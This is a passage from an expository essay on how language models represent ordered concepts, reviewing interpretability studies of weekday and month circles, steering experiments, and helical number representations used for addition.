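This comparison is fairer than most because it includes unordered labels as a candidate. However, most of the maps were into three dimensions, where at most four points can be equidistant. Seven unordered labels need six dimensions to be equidistant, so they are at a disadvantage compared with a circle. This is less of a concern because Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions.

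### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues instead asked when a feature that occupies a plane is one feature rather than two simpler ones plotted together. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, in one of two ways.

The feature is separable if the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places, assuming that knowing one doesn't help us guess the other. The feature is a mixture if it consists of parts that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. Their example is "breed of dog", with one direction for each breed. A passage about a poodle activates the poodle direction and leaves the others at zero. A feature that is neither separable nor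 a mixture is irreducible.

Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each with a score. The separability index is

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a}; \mathbf{b}) ,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one part tells us about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. For a feature in a plane, they tried 1,000 angles and estimated $I$ at each by sorting the points into a grid of 40 by 40 cells. A value near zero means that at some angle the two coordinates are almost independent.

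The mixture index measures how often the feature is close to zero along some direction while it is active. For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ and a shift $c$, let $g = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{f} + c$ be the feature's shifted value along that direction, and let $g_{\text{rms}}$ be the typical (root-mean-square) size of $g$. The index is then

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\, c} \; \Pr\left( |g| < \epsilon\, g_{\text{rms}} \right) .$$

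The mixture index is the largest share of the points that any one narrow band contains. Engels and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so a point counts as close to zero if $|g|$ is less than a tenth of its typical size. If seven equally common dog breeds have orthogonal directions, every breed except the poodle is exactly at zero along the poodle direction, so the index is $6/7 \approx 0.86$. For a regular heptagon, no such band contains more than two of the seven corners, so the index is $2/7 \approx 0.29$. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index.

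Engels and colleagues computed both scores only on planes, which they describe as a tractable approximation. This weakens the contrast, because the seven orthogonal breeds also form a regular heptagon when projected onto a suitable plane, where their mixture index is also 0.29.

A larger limitation, for our purposes, is that the irreducibility test measures whether a set of values belongs together, not whether the values are in order. Both indices depend only on where the points lie, so swapping the names of Monday and Thursday on a ring changes neither score, and the scores are the same for all 5,040 ways of naming the corners. A feature can also have an order without being irreducible. Latitude and longitude are each a linear order, but together they make a separable feature, and whole numbers placed along a single direction don't need a second dimension.

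Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and involve no intervention. In an appendix they consider an alternative based on patching, in which a subspace counts as a representation if, for every pair of prompts, replacing that part of one prompt's activation with the other's changes the model's answer to the other prompt's answer. They did not make this their main definition because it requires a fixed set of prompts, and they wanted to search for features without knowing in advance what to look for. The patching definition would give more evidence that the model uses a subspace, but no more evidence that the subspace represents concepts in order. A model that had learned the days of the week in a shuffled arrangement would still meet it, provided the later layers had learned the same arrangement.

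### Order without positions, and positions without use

If a ring can exist without the right order, can a model have the right order without a ring? Suppose that it represents the seven days by orthogonal unit vectors $\mathbf{e}_0, \dots, \mathbf{e}_6$ and has learned the matrix

$$W = \sum_{k=0}^{6} \mathbf{e}_{k+1}\, \mathbf{e}_k^{\mathsf T} ,$$

with $k+1$ taken modulo 7. Each term of the sum sends one day to the next and all the other days to zero, so $W\mathbf{e}_k = \mathbf{e}_{k+1}$. To find the day five days after Monday, the model multiplies Monday's vector by $W$ five times. It can answer every question about the order of the week, but its seven vectors are all equally far apart, and no test on the vectors alone would find an order among them.

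Such a model is plausible, since *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) uses a general version of this formula to describe how a language model's weights can store links between nearly orthogonal vectors. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) call this associative memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. The vectors $\Phi(u)$ and $\Phi(v)$ for two items can be arbitrary, and the score for $v$ as the successor of $u$ is $\Phi(u)^{\mathsf T} W\, \Phi(v)$, which is high only if the two are directly linked. In what they call geometric memory, the score is $\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$, and the vectors are arranged so that it reflects how many links lie between the items.

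The researchers trained networks to memorise artificial graphs one link at a time. On a very small graph, associative memory formed after two training steps and geometric memory only after about a hundred. When the researchers froze the vectors so that no geometry could form, the networks still memorised the links, so a network can store an order without ordered positions. When the vectors could change, the networks went on to arrange them geometrically, even though the task didn't require it. The graphs contained no natural language, so we can't assume that a large language model treats weekdays the same way.

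Geometric memory in its simplest form can't distinguish the day after Monday from the day before. A dot product is the same in both directions, so on the heptagon Sunday and Tuesday both score 0.62 with Monday. To pick out Tuesday, the model needs something more than positions, such as a turn of 51.4 degrees.

The matrix $W$ contains such a turn. In one plane, the orthogonal vectors have coordinates proportional to $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/7)$, and $W$ rotates that plane by one seventh of a circle. We could discover the ring by studying the map, even though the vectors spread equally in all directions. Cassirer identified a concept with the rule that leads from one member to the next, so a model with no ring could have a serial concept of the week in his sense.

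$W$ looks more like a list than a rule, because it is a sum of seven links, and we could delete the link from Monday to Tuesday and leave the other six intact. A rotation takes every day to the next by the same angle, so we can't break one step without breaking them all. To test for such a shared rule, an experimenter could learn the step from six of the days and see whether it also works for the seventh.

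In the opposite case, a model's activations for the days would form a regular heptagon in calendar order, in a plane that no later part of the model uses. The model would pass every test on positions, including the shortest round trip and the left-out day, but rotating, shuffling or erasing the heptagon would not change the model's answers.

Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in GPT-2's activations, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Guessing would give about 7 and 12. GPT-2 may use its circles for something other than arithmetic, such as predicting which day a news report will mention next. A model can also get the right answers in another way. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, works out "six months after August" partly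 by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary decimal numbers.

### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions for saying that a model represents a concept as a series using ordered positions. The conditions are provisional and are not an established standard in the field.

1. *The positions follow the order.* For a cyclic concept, the shortest round trip should match the calendar, and for a linear one, the rank correlation should be close to 1. Equal spacing isn't necessary. Orthogonal vectors fail this condition, and so does a ring with shuffled names.

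2. *We can read off the position for new inputs.* A map fitted to some prompts should work on others. For a concept with few values, it should also work for a value that played no part in the fitting. Without that, the map might contain an order that the researcher put there.

3. *Changing the position changes the answer accordingly.* If we move an activation from Monday's place to Friday's, the answer to "two days later" should change from Wednesday to Sunday. A ring that nothing in the model uses fails here.

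4. *The model uses the step from one member to the next.* The same operation should lead from Monday to Tuesday and from Friday to Saturday, and an operation learned on some members should carry over to the rest.

5. *For continuous series only, positions in between mean values in between.* Halfway between the positions for two o'clock and three o'clock, we should find something that the model treats as half past two.

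The fourth condition is the most demanding of those that apply to the weekdays, and the easiest to confuse with another, the third. Suppose that a model uses the seven places on the ring only to look up answers in a table of 49 entries, one for each day and each number of days from 1 to 7. Moving an activation from Monday's place to Friday's would change the answer correctly, so the model would satisfy the third condition. Someone who prefers class labels could easily accept this result, since the seven places would serve as seven names. Only a common step supports the constructive claim in Cassirer's theory, that the relation produces the members. The orthogonal vectors with their matrix $W$ show that a model might have the step without the positions. Such a model would not be an example of ordered geometry, but it could still support the serial view.

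The fifth condition is close to what Gupta and colleagues call the continuous manifold assumption. When researchers draw a smooth curve through seven averages, the stretches between them are interpolated. To test whether those stretches mean anything, Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs whose activations fall there. They tried sentences with a time of day, sentences that were ambiguous between two days, and ordinary web text. None of these filled the gaps, and moving an activation partway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted.

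That counts against a continuous ring of time, but not against a series of seven days. The whole numbers, too, have an order even though no whole number lies between 3 and 4.

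## Days and months arranged on a circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring in a search that did not use the calendar. They wanted to know whether language models have features that need a plane, and searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for them. Each entry in such a dictionary is a single direction, but a circle still leaves a recognisable pattern there.

### Finding circles in a dictionary

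If a model places the values of a concept on a circle, an autoencoder with only two directions for that circle must use both on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With more directions, it does better to spread many of them around the circle and activate only the few that point towards the current value. An autoencoder with ten directions did this in a trial on artificial data. Neighbouring directions on the circle point almost the same way, so a program that groups similar directions should put them all in one cluster. When Engels and colleagues hid two circles in a ten-dimensional space, this procedure recovered both almost exactly.

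They then sorted the features in Bloom's dictionary for layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations using only the features in that cluster and plotted the result. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and picked out three in which the points went around in order: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so a round shape alone doesn't show that a concept is cyclic.

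The researchers also scored all 1,000 clusters for irreducibility, multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the two indices another way, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. The researchers had already picked out the circles by eye, so these ranks only test whether the indices score them highly too, and for the months the result depends on the formula.

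Engels and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for Mistral 7B, an open model from Mistral AI, on over a billion tokens, with 65,536 directions each. A simpler grouping method produced about 2,700 clusters at layer 8. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these and again found circles for days and months, but no other clear case. This gives little support to the view that concepts in general are series. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them, for instance because most need more than two dimensions.

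Mistral's circles contained a few extra words, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. A weekend is the two days together, not a moment between them, so the model has placed a class near its members. This is possible because those members are neighbours in the order of the days.

### Calendar questions

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them two sets of questions. One used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with every day and every number from one to seven. The other asked about months, with numbers from one to twelve.

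| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2's circles don't enable it to do calendar arithmetic. Llama and Mistral can do much of it when the sums are phrased in days or months, but both failed when the sums were written as plain modular addition, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

The study lists every mistake that the two larger models, Mistral and Llama, made. Of Mistral's 18 wrong days, 13 are exactly one day too early, where random errors would give about three. Of its 19 wrong months, 17 are one month too early. These errors follow the order of the calendar, but they need not come from small slips along a ring, because counting the starting day or month as the first would produce the same errors. Llama's 20 wrong days show no such pattern. Of these, 18 are Tuesday or Thursday, which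 looks more like a preference for certain words.

### Moving the model to another day

The interventions came next. On the token that names the day, the circle was visible in the two largest principal components at many layers. To locate it precisely, Engels and colleagues fitted what they call a circular probe. They reduced each activation to its first five principal components, $\mathbf{y}_j$ for prompt $j$, and chose the $2 \times 5$ matrix $P$ that minimises

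$$\sum_j \left\| P\,\mathbf{y}_j - \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k_j}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k_j}{7}\right) \right\|^2 ,$$

where $k_j$ is the number of the day in the prompt, from 0 to 6. For months, 12 takes the place of 7.

They then replaced the prompt day's point on the circle in the activation with another day's ideal point. They computed this point from the new day's number alone, without copying anything from a run on that day. They set everything outside the circle to its average over all prompts, in case the model also encoded the day there. They repeated this for every prompt with each of the remaining days or months, for a total of 294 weekday interventions and 1,584 month interventions per layer.

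In the early layers, writing a point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than copying all five components from a run on the new day. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, because by then the models had copied the day to the last token of the prompt. The circle is therefore enough to change which day these models use, but because the experiment averaged out everything else, it can't show that they normally rely on the circle alone.

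A further test makes it less likely that the probe created the ring, a concern because the researchers fitted the probe using the names of the days. Mistral's cluster of dictionary directions, which came from general text and not from the calendar prompts, defines its own plane. Engels and colleagues fitted a circle inside that plane and repeated the intervention. They measured success by the logit of the old answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative number means that the new answer has the higher logit. At layer 8, the ordinary probe scored −2.58 and the one from the dictionary −2.01. When they used the same two probes at layer 6 without refitting them, the one from the dictionary carried over much better, scoring −2.32 compared with 0.03 for the ordinary one.

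The experiments so far moved the activation only to the positions of the seven days, which could still be seven unrelated labels. The researchers then tested points that don't correspond to any day. In layer 5 of Mistral, they set the activation to 2,100 points, at 100 angles and at distances from the centre of 0 to 2 times the circle's radius, and recorded which day got the highest logit. The result depended on the angle, so even a point far outside the circle produced the day that lay in its direction.

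This result is consistent with a ring, but it can't show whether the model treats the angle as a continuous quantity. The researchers recorded only the highest-scoring day at each point, so the plane would have divided into one region per answer whether the model's state changed gradually from Monday to Tuesday or switched abruptly at a border.

### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in the circles from the dictionaries, the days form tight groups at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To fill the gaps, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the activations at layer 30 onto the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The early versions lay nearer to the previous day and the late versions nearer to the next one. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They took this as evidence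 that the circle represents time as continuous, but they did not test whether the small shifts affect what the model does.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied the effect on behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token, just before the model answers, at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven points, and drew a smooth closed cubic spline through them. Because the activations come from just before the answer, the ring represents the answers rather than the days named in the questions.

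Averaging by answer removes differences due to the starting day or the number of days alone, leaving only those that depend on the answer. In the 49 weekday questions, each answer occurs once with every starting day and once with every number, so whatever either contributes on its own is the same in all seven averages. Engels and colleagues had seen no circle for the answer in the main components at this position until they subtracted everything they could explain by the starting day and the number of days.

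The model's outputs also formed a ring. For each answer, Wurgaft and colleagues listed the probabilities the model gave to the seven days, plus an eighth entry for all other words, and treated the list as a point. The model put most of the probability on one day and spread the rest over its neighbours, so the points followed calendar order around the ring. Distances along the activation ring correlated with distances along the output ring at 0.99, while straight-line distances between activations correlated with them at 0.89. For months, the correlations were 0.89 along the rings and 0.53 for straight-line distances. These correlations are less informative than they might seem, because any two closed curves that pass through the seven days in the same order at fairly even intervals would correlate highly.

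The steering experiment is more informative. For each of the 42 ordered pairs of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps, once along the curve and once along a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight path, it tended to jump between non-neighbouring days, which they call teleportation.

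They measured how far each steered output $p$ lay from the nearest point $q$ on the ring of natural outputs by

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i} ,$$

which is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical. Added up along the path, the distance averaged 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line, and 0.36 against 1.09 for months. They also worked in the other direction, choosing a path along the ring of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found kept closer to the curve than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42.

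Following the ring is clearly a better way to steer the answer than cutting across it, but the result is weaker as evidence of continuity. The researchers drew the curve through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so those answers would come up in turn even if the stretches between them had no meaning. The evidence for continuity is the smooth change in probability from one day to the next. The comparison with the straight line was also slightly uneven, because the researchers replaced only 64 principal components of the activation on the curve but the whole activation on the straight line. This may account for part of the difference in steering.

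### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues tested the gaps directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that mention a day without asking about it, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." After such a sentence, the seven weekday tokens together get only about 2 per cent of the next-word probability, compared with 74 per cent after the arithmetic questions. Any steps in the model's response are therefore less likely to arise because the model has to answer with one of seven days.

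They moved the weekday token's activation around the ring at layer 2 in equal steps and measured how much the output and the later activations changed. Steps near a day changed them very little, while steps between days changed them a lot, so the response had seven plateaus, one around each day.

They mapped this more fully by calculating how strongly a small push to the activation at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28, at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. The map had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. For pushes along the ring, which are the ones that matter here, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days, but averaged over all directions it was only 1.12 times as sensitive. The two ratios were 6.7 and 1.3 in Mistral, and 1.34 and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Along the ring, then, the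 pattern is strong in Llama and Mistral and faint in GPT-2 XL.

The names of the days might have produced the pattern, since moving around the ring changes their logits a lot even when their probabilities are tiny. Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens from the output and measured again. The effect shrank, but its seven peaks remained.

The time of day is the obvious candidate to fill the gaps between days, if anything does. In sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday.", the hour shifted the activation slightly round the ring, in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported. The shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring ran evenly from one midnight to the next, the last hours of a day would lie about 25 degrees from the middle of that day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.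 Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the ring, mostly along one direction nearly perpendicular to it.

The researchers then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the hour it predicted. If the weekday ring represented continuous time, steering halfway to the next day should change the predicted hour by twelve hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same amount off the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by 1.1 hours one way and 1.8 hours the other. The model represents the time of day in a form that affects its predictions, but not on the weekday ring.

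Another candidate is uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five degrees of preference between the two days. As the preference weakened, the activation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring, rather than round the ring towards the other day. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle stayed about a fifth of a day from the nearest spoke. Simply averaging the two days' positions would have put the angle a whole day from either spoke.

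This evidence is least clear for neighbouring days, whose spokes are so close that the two groups of activations did not separate cleanly. It would matter most for these days, because they are the only ones for which a position on the arc between them could sensibly represent uncertainty. The arc from Monday to Wednesday, for example, passes through Tuesday, which someone hesitating between Monday and Wednesday has ruled out.

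For the last test, the researchers did not guess in advance what the gaps between days might contain. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day of the week, then used about a third to locate the ring and analysed the remaining 32,799. At first the points for each day scattered widely, and many fell between days. Their typical distance from their own centre was 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart.

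Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the whole ring but rarely rotated it. For each excerpt, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final word with each of the other six days, averaged the seven activations and subtracted the average. This removes any shift shared by all seven days but would leave a rotation around the ring in place. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the points formed seven separate clusters, each in line with its day.

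### Why late steering looks smooth

Wurgaft and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues used the same model and drew the same kind of curve, but got a smooth response in one case and a staircase in the other. The main difference is how much computation comes after the steering. At layer 28 only a few layers remain, and the model turns the activation almost directly into logits. To see what follows from that, suppose that nothing remained but the last step, which gives each word $w$ the logit $\mathbf{u}_w \cdot \mathbf{x}$. If we blend the activations for two answers as $\mathbf{x}(t) = (1-t)\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{Mon}} + t\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{Tue}}$, then

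$$\log \frac{p_{\text{Tue}}}{p_{\text{Mon}}} = (\mathbf{u}_{\text{Tue}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mon}}) \cdot \mathbf{x}(t) ,$$

which changes at a constant rate as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The probability therefore passes smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, but it would do the same between "Monday" and "purple". Near the output, a smooth transition is what we should expect between any two words, whether or not the points between them represent anything.

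An activation at layer 2 still passes through most of the network, and later layers can shrink some differences and enlarge others. Gupta and colleagues found that when they steered at layer 2, the contrast between the days and the gaps between them grew from layer to layer. A point slightly off Monday ended up close to where Monday itself would have, and a point near the border moved quickly to one side.

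They also repeated the experiment on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the day in the question at layer 2 gave steps, and steering the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth curve. This comparison changes both the layer and the ring, which was hard to avoid because steering at the answer's position did not work before layer 18 and steering the named day had stopped working by layer 22. The growing contrast within a single set of runs is therefore better evidence for their explanation.

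The two studies are compatible if we treat their questions as separate. A curve through the seven answers is a good guide for controlling the model's output, but that doesn't show that the model uses every point on the curve.

Gupta and colleagues note several limits to their results. Low sensitivity is common around activations that occur naturally, but nobody fully understands why, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies such activations. The high sensitivity between days could also be partly a product of the curve they chose. They studied only weekdays, which are discrete to begin with, and suggest colour as a better test because its shades run into each other. Months have not been tested this way either, so the evidence against a continuous ring is so far limited to weekdays.

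### What each side can claim

The seven spokes fit the view that concepts are classes. If later layers respond the same way to every activation near Monday, its exact position on the ring makes little difference, and the activation works much like a name. Uncertainty fits this view too, since a less definite Monday is a weaker Monday activation rather than one shifted toward Tuesday. Seven features, each with a label and a strength, would describe most of this structure well.

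Seven independent labels don't explain why Monday lies next to Tuesday on the circle. Someone who views concepts as classes can answer that the arrangement comes from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months occur together depends on the interval between them, and they prove that such statistics produce circles in simple models of word meaning. On this reading, the model picks up the order from its training text but has no rule for it.

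The seven spokes rule out a continuum, but they can still form a series, because a series can have gaps, as the whole numbers do. Cassirer's account, which follows Dedekind, fits separate states better than a continuous ring. Dedekind requires every member of a series to have a unique successor, but no point on a continuous circle has a next point, because there are always others in between. With seven separate states in calendar order, "the day after Monday" refers to a definite state.

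But for the view of concepts as series, the circular arrangement alone shows only that the positions follow the order. Engels and colleagues also intervened on Mistral and Llama and found that changing the position changes the answer. None of these experiments estimated the step from one day to the next on some of the days and then tested it on the others, so they don't establish whether the models have a common step. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama partly relies on ordinary decimal addition for months, which is a reason not to assume that they do.

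## Numbers, years and dates on lines and helices

Early studies of ordered quantities in language models looked for straight lines and found years and places laid out along them. A line seems a more natural shape for the whole numbers than a circle, because counting up from 1 never leads back to 1. Later studies found that models also place each number on several circles at once, so 14 can lie closer to 24 than to 15.

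### Years and places on straight lines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, compiled six datasets. Three covered places in the world, the United States and New York City. The other three covered historical figures from the past 3,000 years with their years of death, works of art and entertainment since the 1950s with their release dates, and news headlines from 2010 to 2020. The researchers ran these entries through open Llama-2 and Pythia models and fitted linear probes to the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at every layer to predict the coordinates or the date. A probe predicts a date as $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + c$, so if it works, later dates lie further along the direction $\mathbf{w}$. They also found single neurons whose activity varied with place or time, and ran basic interventions to check that the model used them.

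Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, both read and changed numeric properties in model activations. They asked models for facts such as a person's year of birth, used regression to find directions that predict the model's answer, and shifted the activation along one direction at a time. The stated year changed accordingly, and they found such directions in every model they examined. They call the representation monotonic, meaning that shifting the activation one way makes the year later, though equal shifts need not add equal numbers of years. The shifts also had large side effects, so some of these directions may represent a general range of numbers rather than birth years in particular.

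A probe for dates can score well without capturing their fine order. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that sorting a set of historical figures into three eras (before 500, 500 to 1400, and after 1400) accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in their years of death. Sorting them into centuries accounts for almost all of it, so a probe that could tell only the century would have an $R^2$, the share of the variation it explains, close to 1. In the same analysis, a probe on vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached an $R^2$ of 0.50, but within a century the vectors hardly ordered the figures, with a correlation of 0.05. A good score over 3,000 years is therefore compatible with a rough classification into periods, although these results concern word vectors and don't show that Llama-2 lacks the finer order.

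A linear probe can also fit well when the representation is curved. The steps of a spiral staircase rise evenly as they turn, so a probe that read only their height would fit perfectly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) predicted the number of characters in a line of text with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the activations follow a strongly curved path. Models may not represent places on a flat map either. Tiblias and colleagues tested three models and found that a sphere fitted their representations of the world's cities better than a plane in all three. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found a spherical representation of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. In six of seven models, a map fitted to all but one object could place the omitted object, with a median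 error of 12 to 21 degrees at best.

A line is too imprecise for exact sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a line to the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each number. Adding two numbers' positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of the sums below 100, whereas GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent right.

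### The helix

To find out what GPT-J uses instead, Kantamneni and Tegmark took its activations for the numbers 0 to 360, each of which is a single token. They applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They also found that the numbers up to 99 advance roughly along a straight direction, with a sudden jump at 100. They put both findings into one formula for the activation $\mathbf{x}_a$ of the number $a$:

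$$\mathbf{x}_a \approx C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \Big(a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \dots,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big)^{\mathsf T} .$$

The first entry of $B(a)$ is the straight component, and each pair after it is a point on a circle with period $T_i$. The matrix $C$ gives every entry a direction and a size in activation space. With one period, the result is an ordinary helix, shaped like a spring. With several periods, the circles share one straight component, and the researchers call the result a generalised helix. They chose periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, adding 100 because it was strong in the data and because we write numbers in base 10. For whole numbers, the circle of period 2 is two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

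They fitted $C$ by linear regression, after reducing each activation to 100 principal components. To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran sums with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix's value for the correct number, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. They compared the helix with four other replacements: the correct number's full activation, the first nine principal components of that activation, the circles without the straight component, and a polynomial of degree nine. The table gives the average effect of each replacement as a percentage of the full activation's effect, at the layer where each worked best. A figure above 100 means the replacement raised the logit more than the full activation did.

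| Task for GPT-J | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the circles alone do almost as well as the whole helix, so the straight component contributes little, even though it is the part that linear probes detect. On three of the other tasks, the principal components do better than the helix, which means the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix formula does not capture.

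Several checks make it unlikely that the formula fits only because it is flexible. When the researchers fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers, it outperformed the principal components on the remaining 20 per cent. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect on the answers. Erasing the helix from the activation damaged addition about as much as erasing the whole activation. Fits to Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

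### Adding numbers by adding angles

On a circle of period $T$, the number $a$ lies at the angle $360a/T$ degrees. The angles for $a$ and $b$ add up to the angle for $a+b$, so rotating a point by the angle for $b$ adds $b$ to its number. Interpretability researchers call this the Clock algorithm and first found it in very small networks trained on modular addition.

To add 27 and 35, we can add their angles on each circle separately. With period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 27 lies at 252 degrees and 35 at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, so the answer ends in 2. With period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles 97.2 and 126 add up to 223.2, the position of 62. In principle the circle of period 100 would be enough, but an error of 2 degrees there would change the answer. On the circle of period 10, an error has to exceed 18 degrees to change the final digit,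 so we can use the circle of period 100 for the approximate value and circles with shorter periods to correct it.

All four periods divide 100, so 20 and 120 have the same position on every circle. The circles alone give the numbers from 0 to 99 a cyclic order, with 0 following 99. To represent the linear order of the whole numbers, the model needs something else, such as the straight component.

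A network doesn't store angles, only their cosines and sines, so it would have to use identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J adds $a$ and $b$ across its 28 layers. A few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for $a+b$ reproduced the last token's effect better than 27 principal components did.

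However, the researchers could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines inside the model. They know what goes into layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, but not how those layers combine the two angles. The helix for $a+b$ explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, although Llama got 98 per cent of the sums correct, against 80.5 for GPT-J and 77.2 for Pythia. The researchers think Llama probably uses a modified method.

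### The numbers 14, 15 and 24

On the weekday ring, successive days are neighbours. To see what several circles do to neighbouring numbers, suppose that a model uses the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, that every circle has radius 1, and that there is no straight component. The squared distance between two numbers that differ by $\delta$ is then

$$\sum_{T} 4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi\delta}{T}\right) .$$

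| From 14 to | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.00 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 5.77 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 1.38 | 0.02 | 5.02 |
| 19 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 8.10 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The number 24 is by far the closest of these to 14, while 15 is farther away than 64. Every number ending in 4 has a squared distance of at most 4 from 14, and every other number has one of at least 5. Grouping the numbers by closeness would therefore give ten groups, one for each last digit. Each group is a residue class, the set of all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, here 10.

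This result depends on the radii. If the circle of period 100 were 3.9 times as large as the others, 15 and 24 would be equally far from 14. With equal circles, a straight component advancing by 0.23 per number would have the same effect. Real radii differ between circles, so we have to measure them to know which numbers are neighbours.

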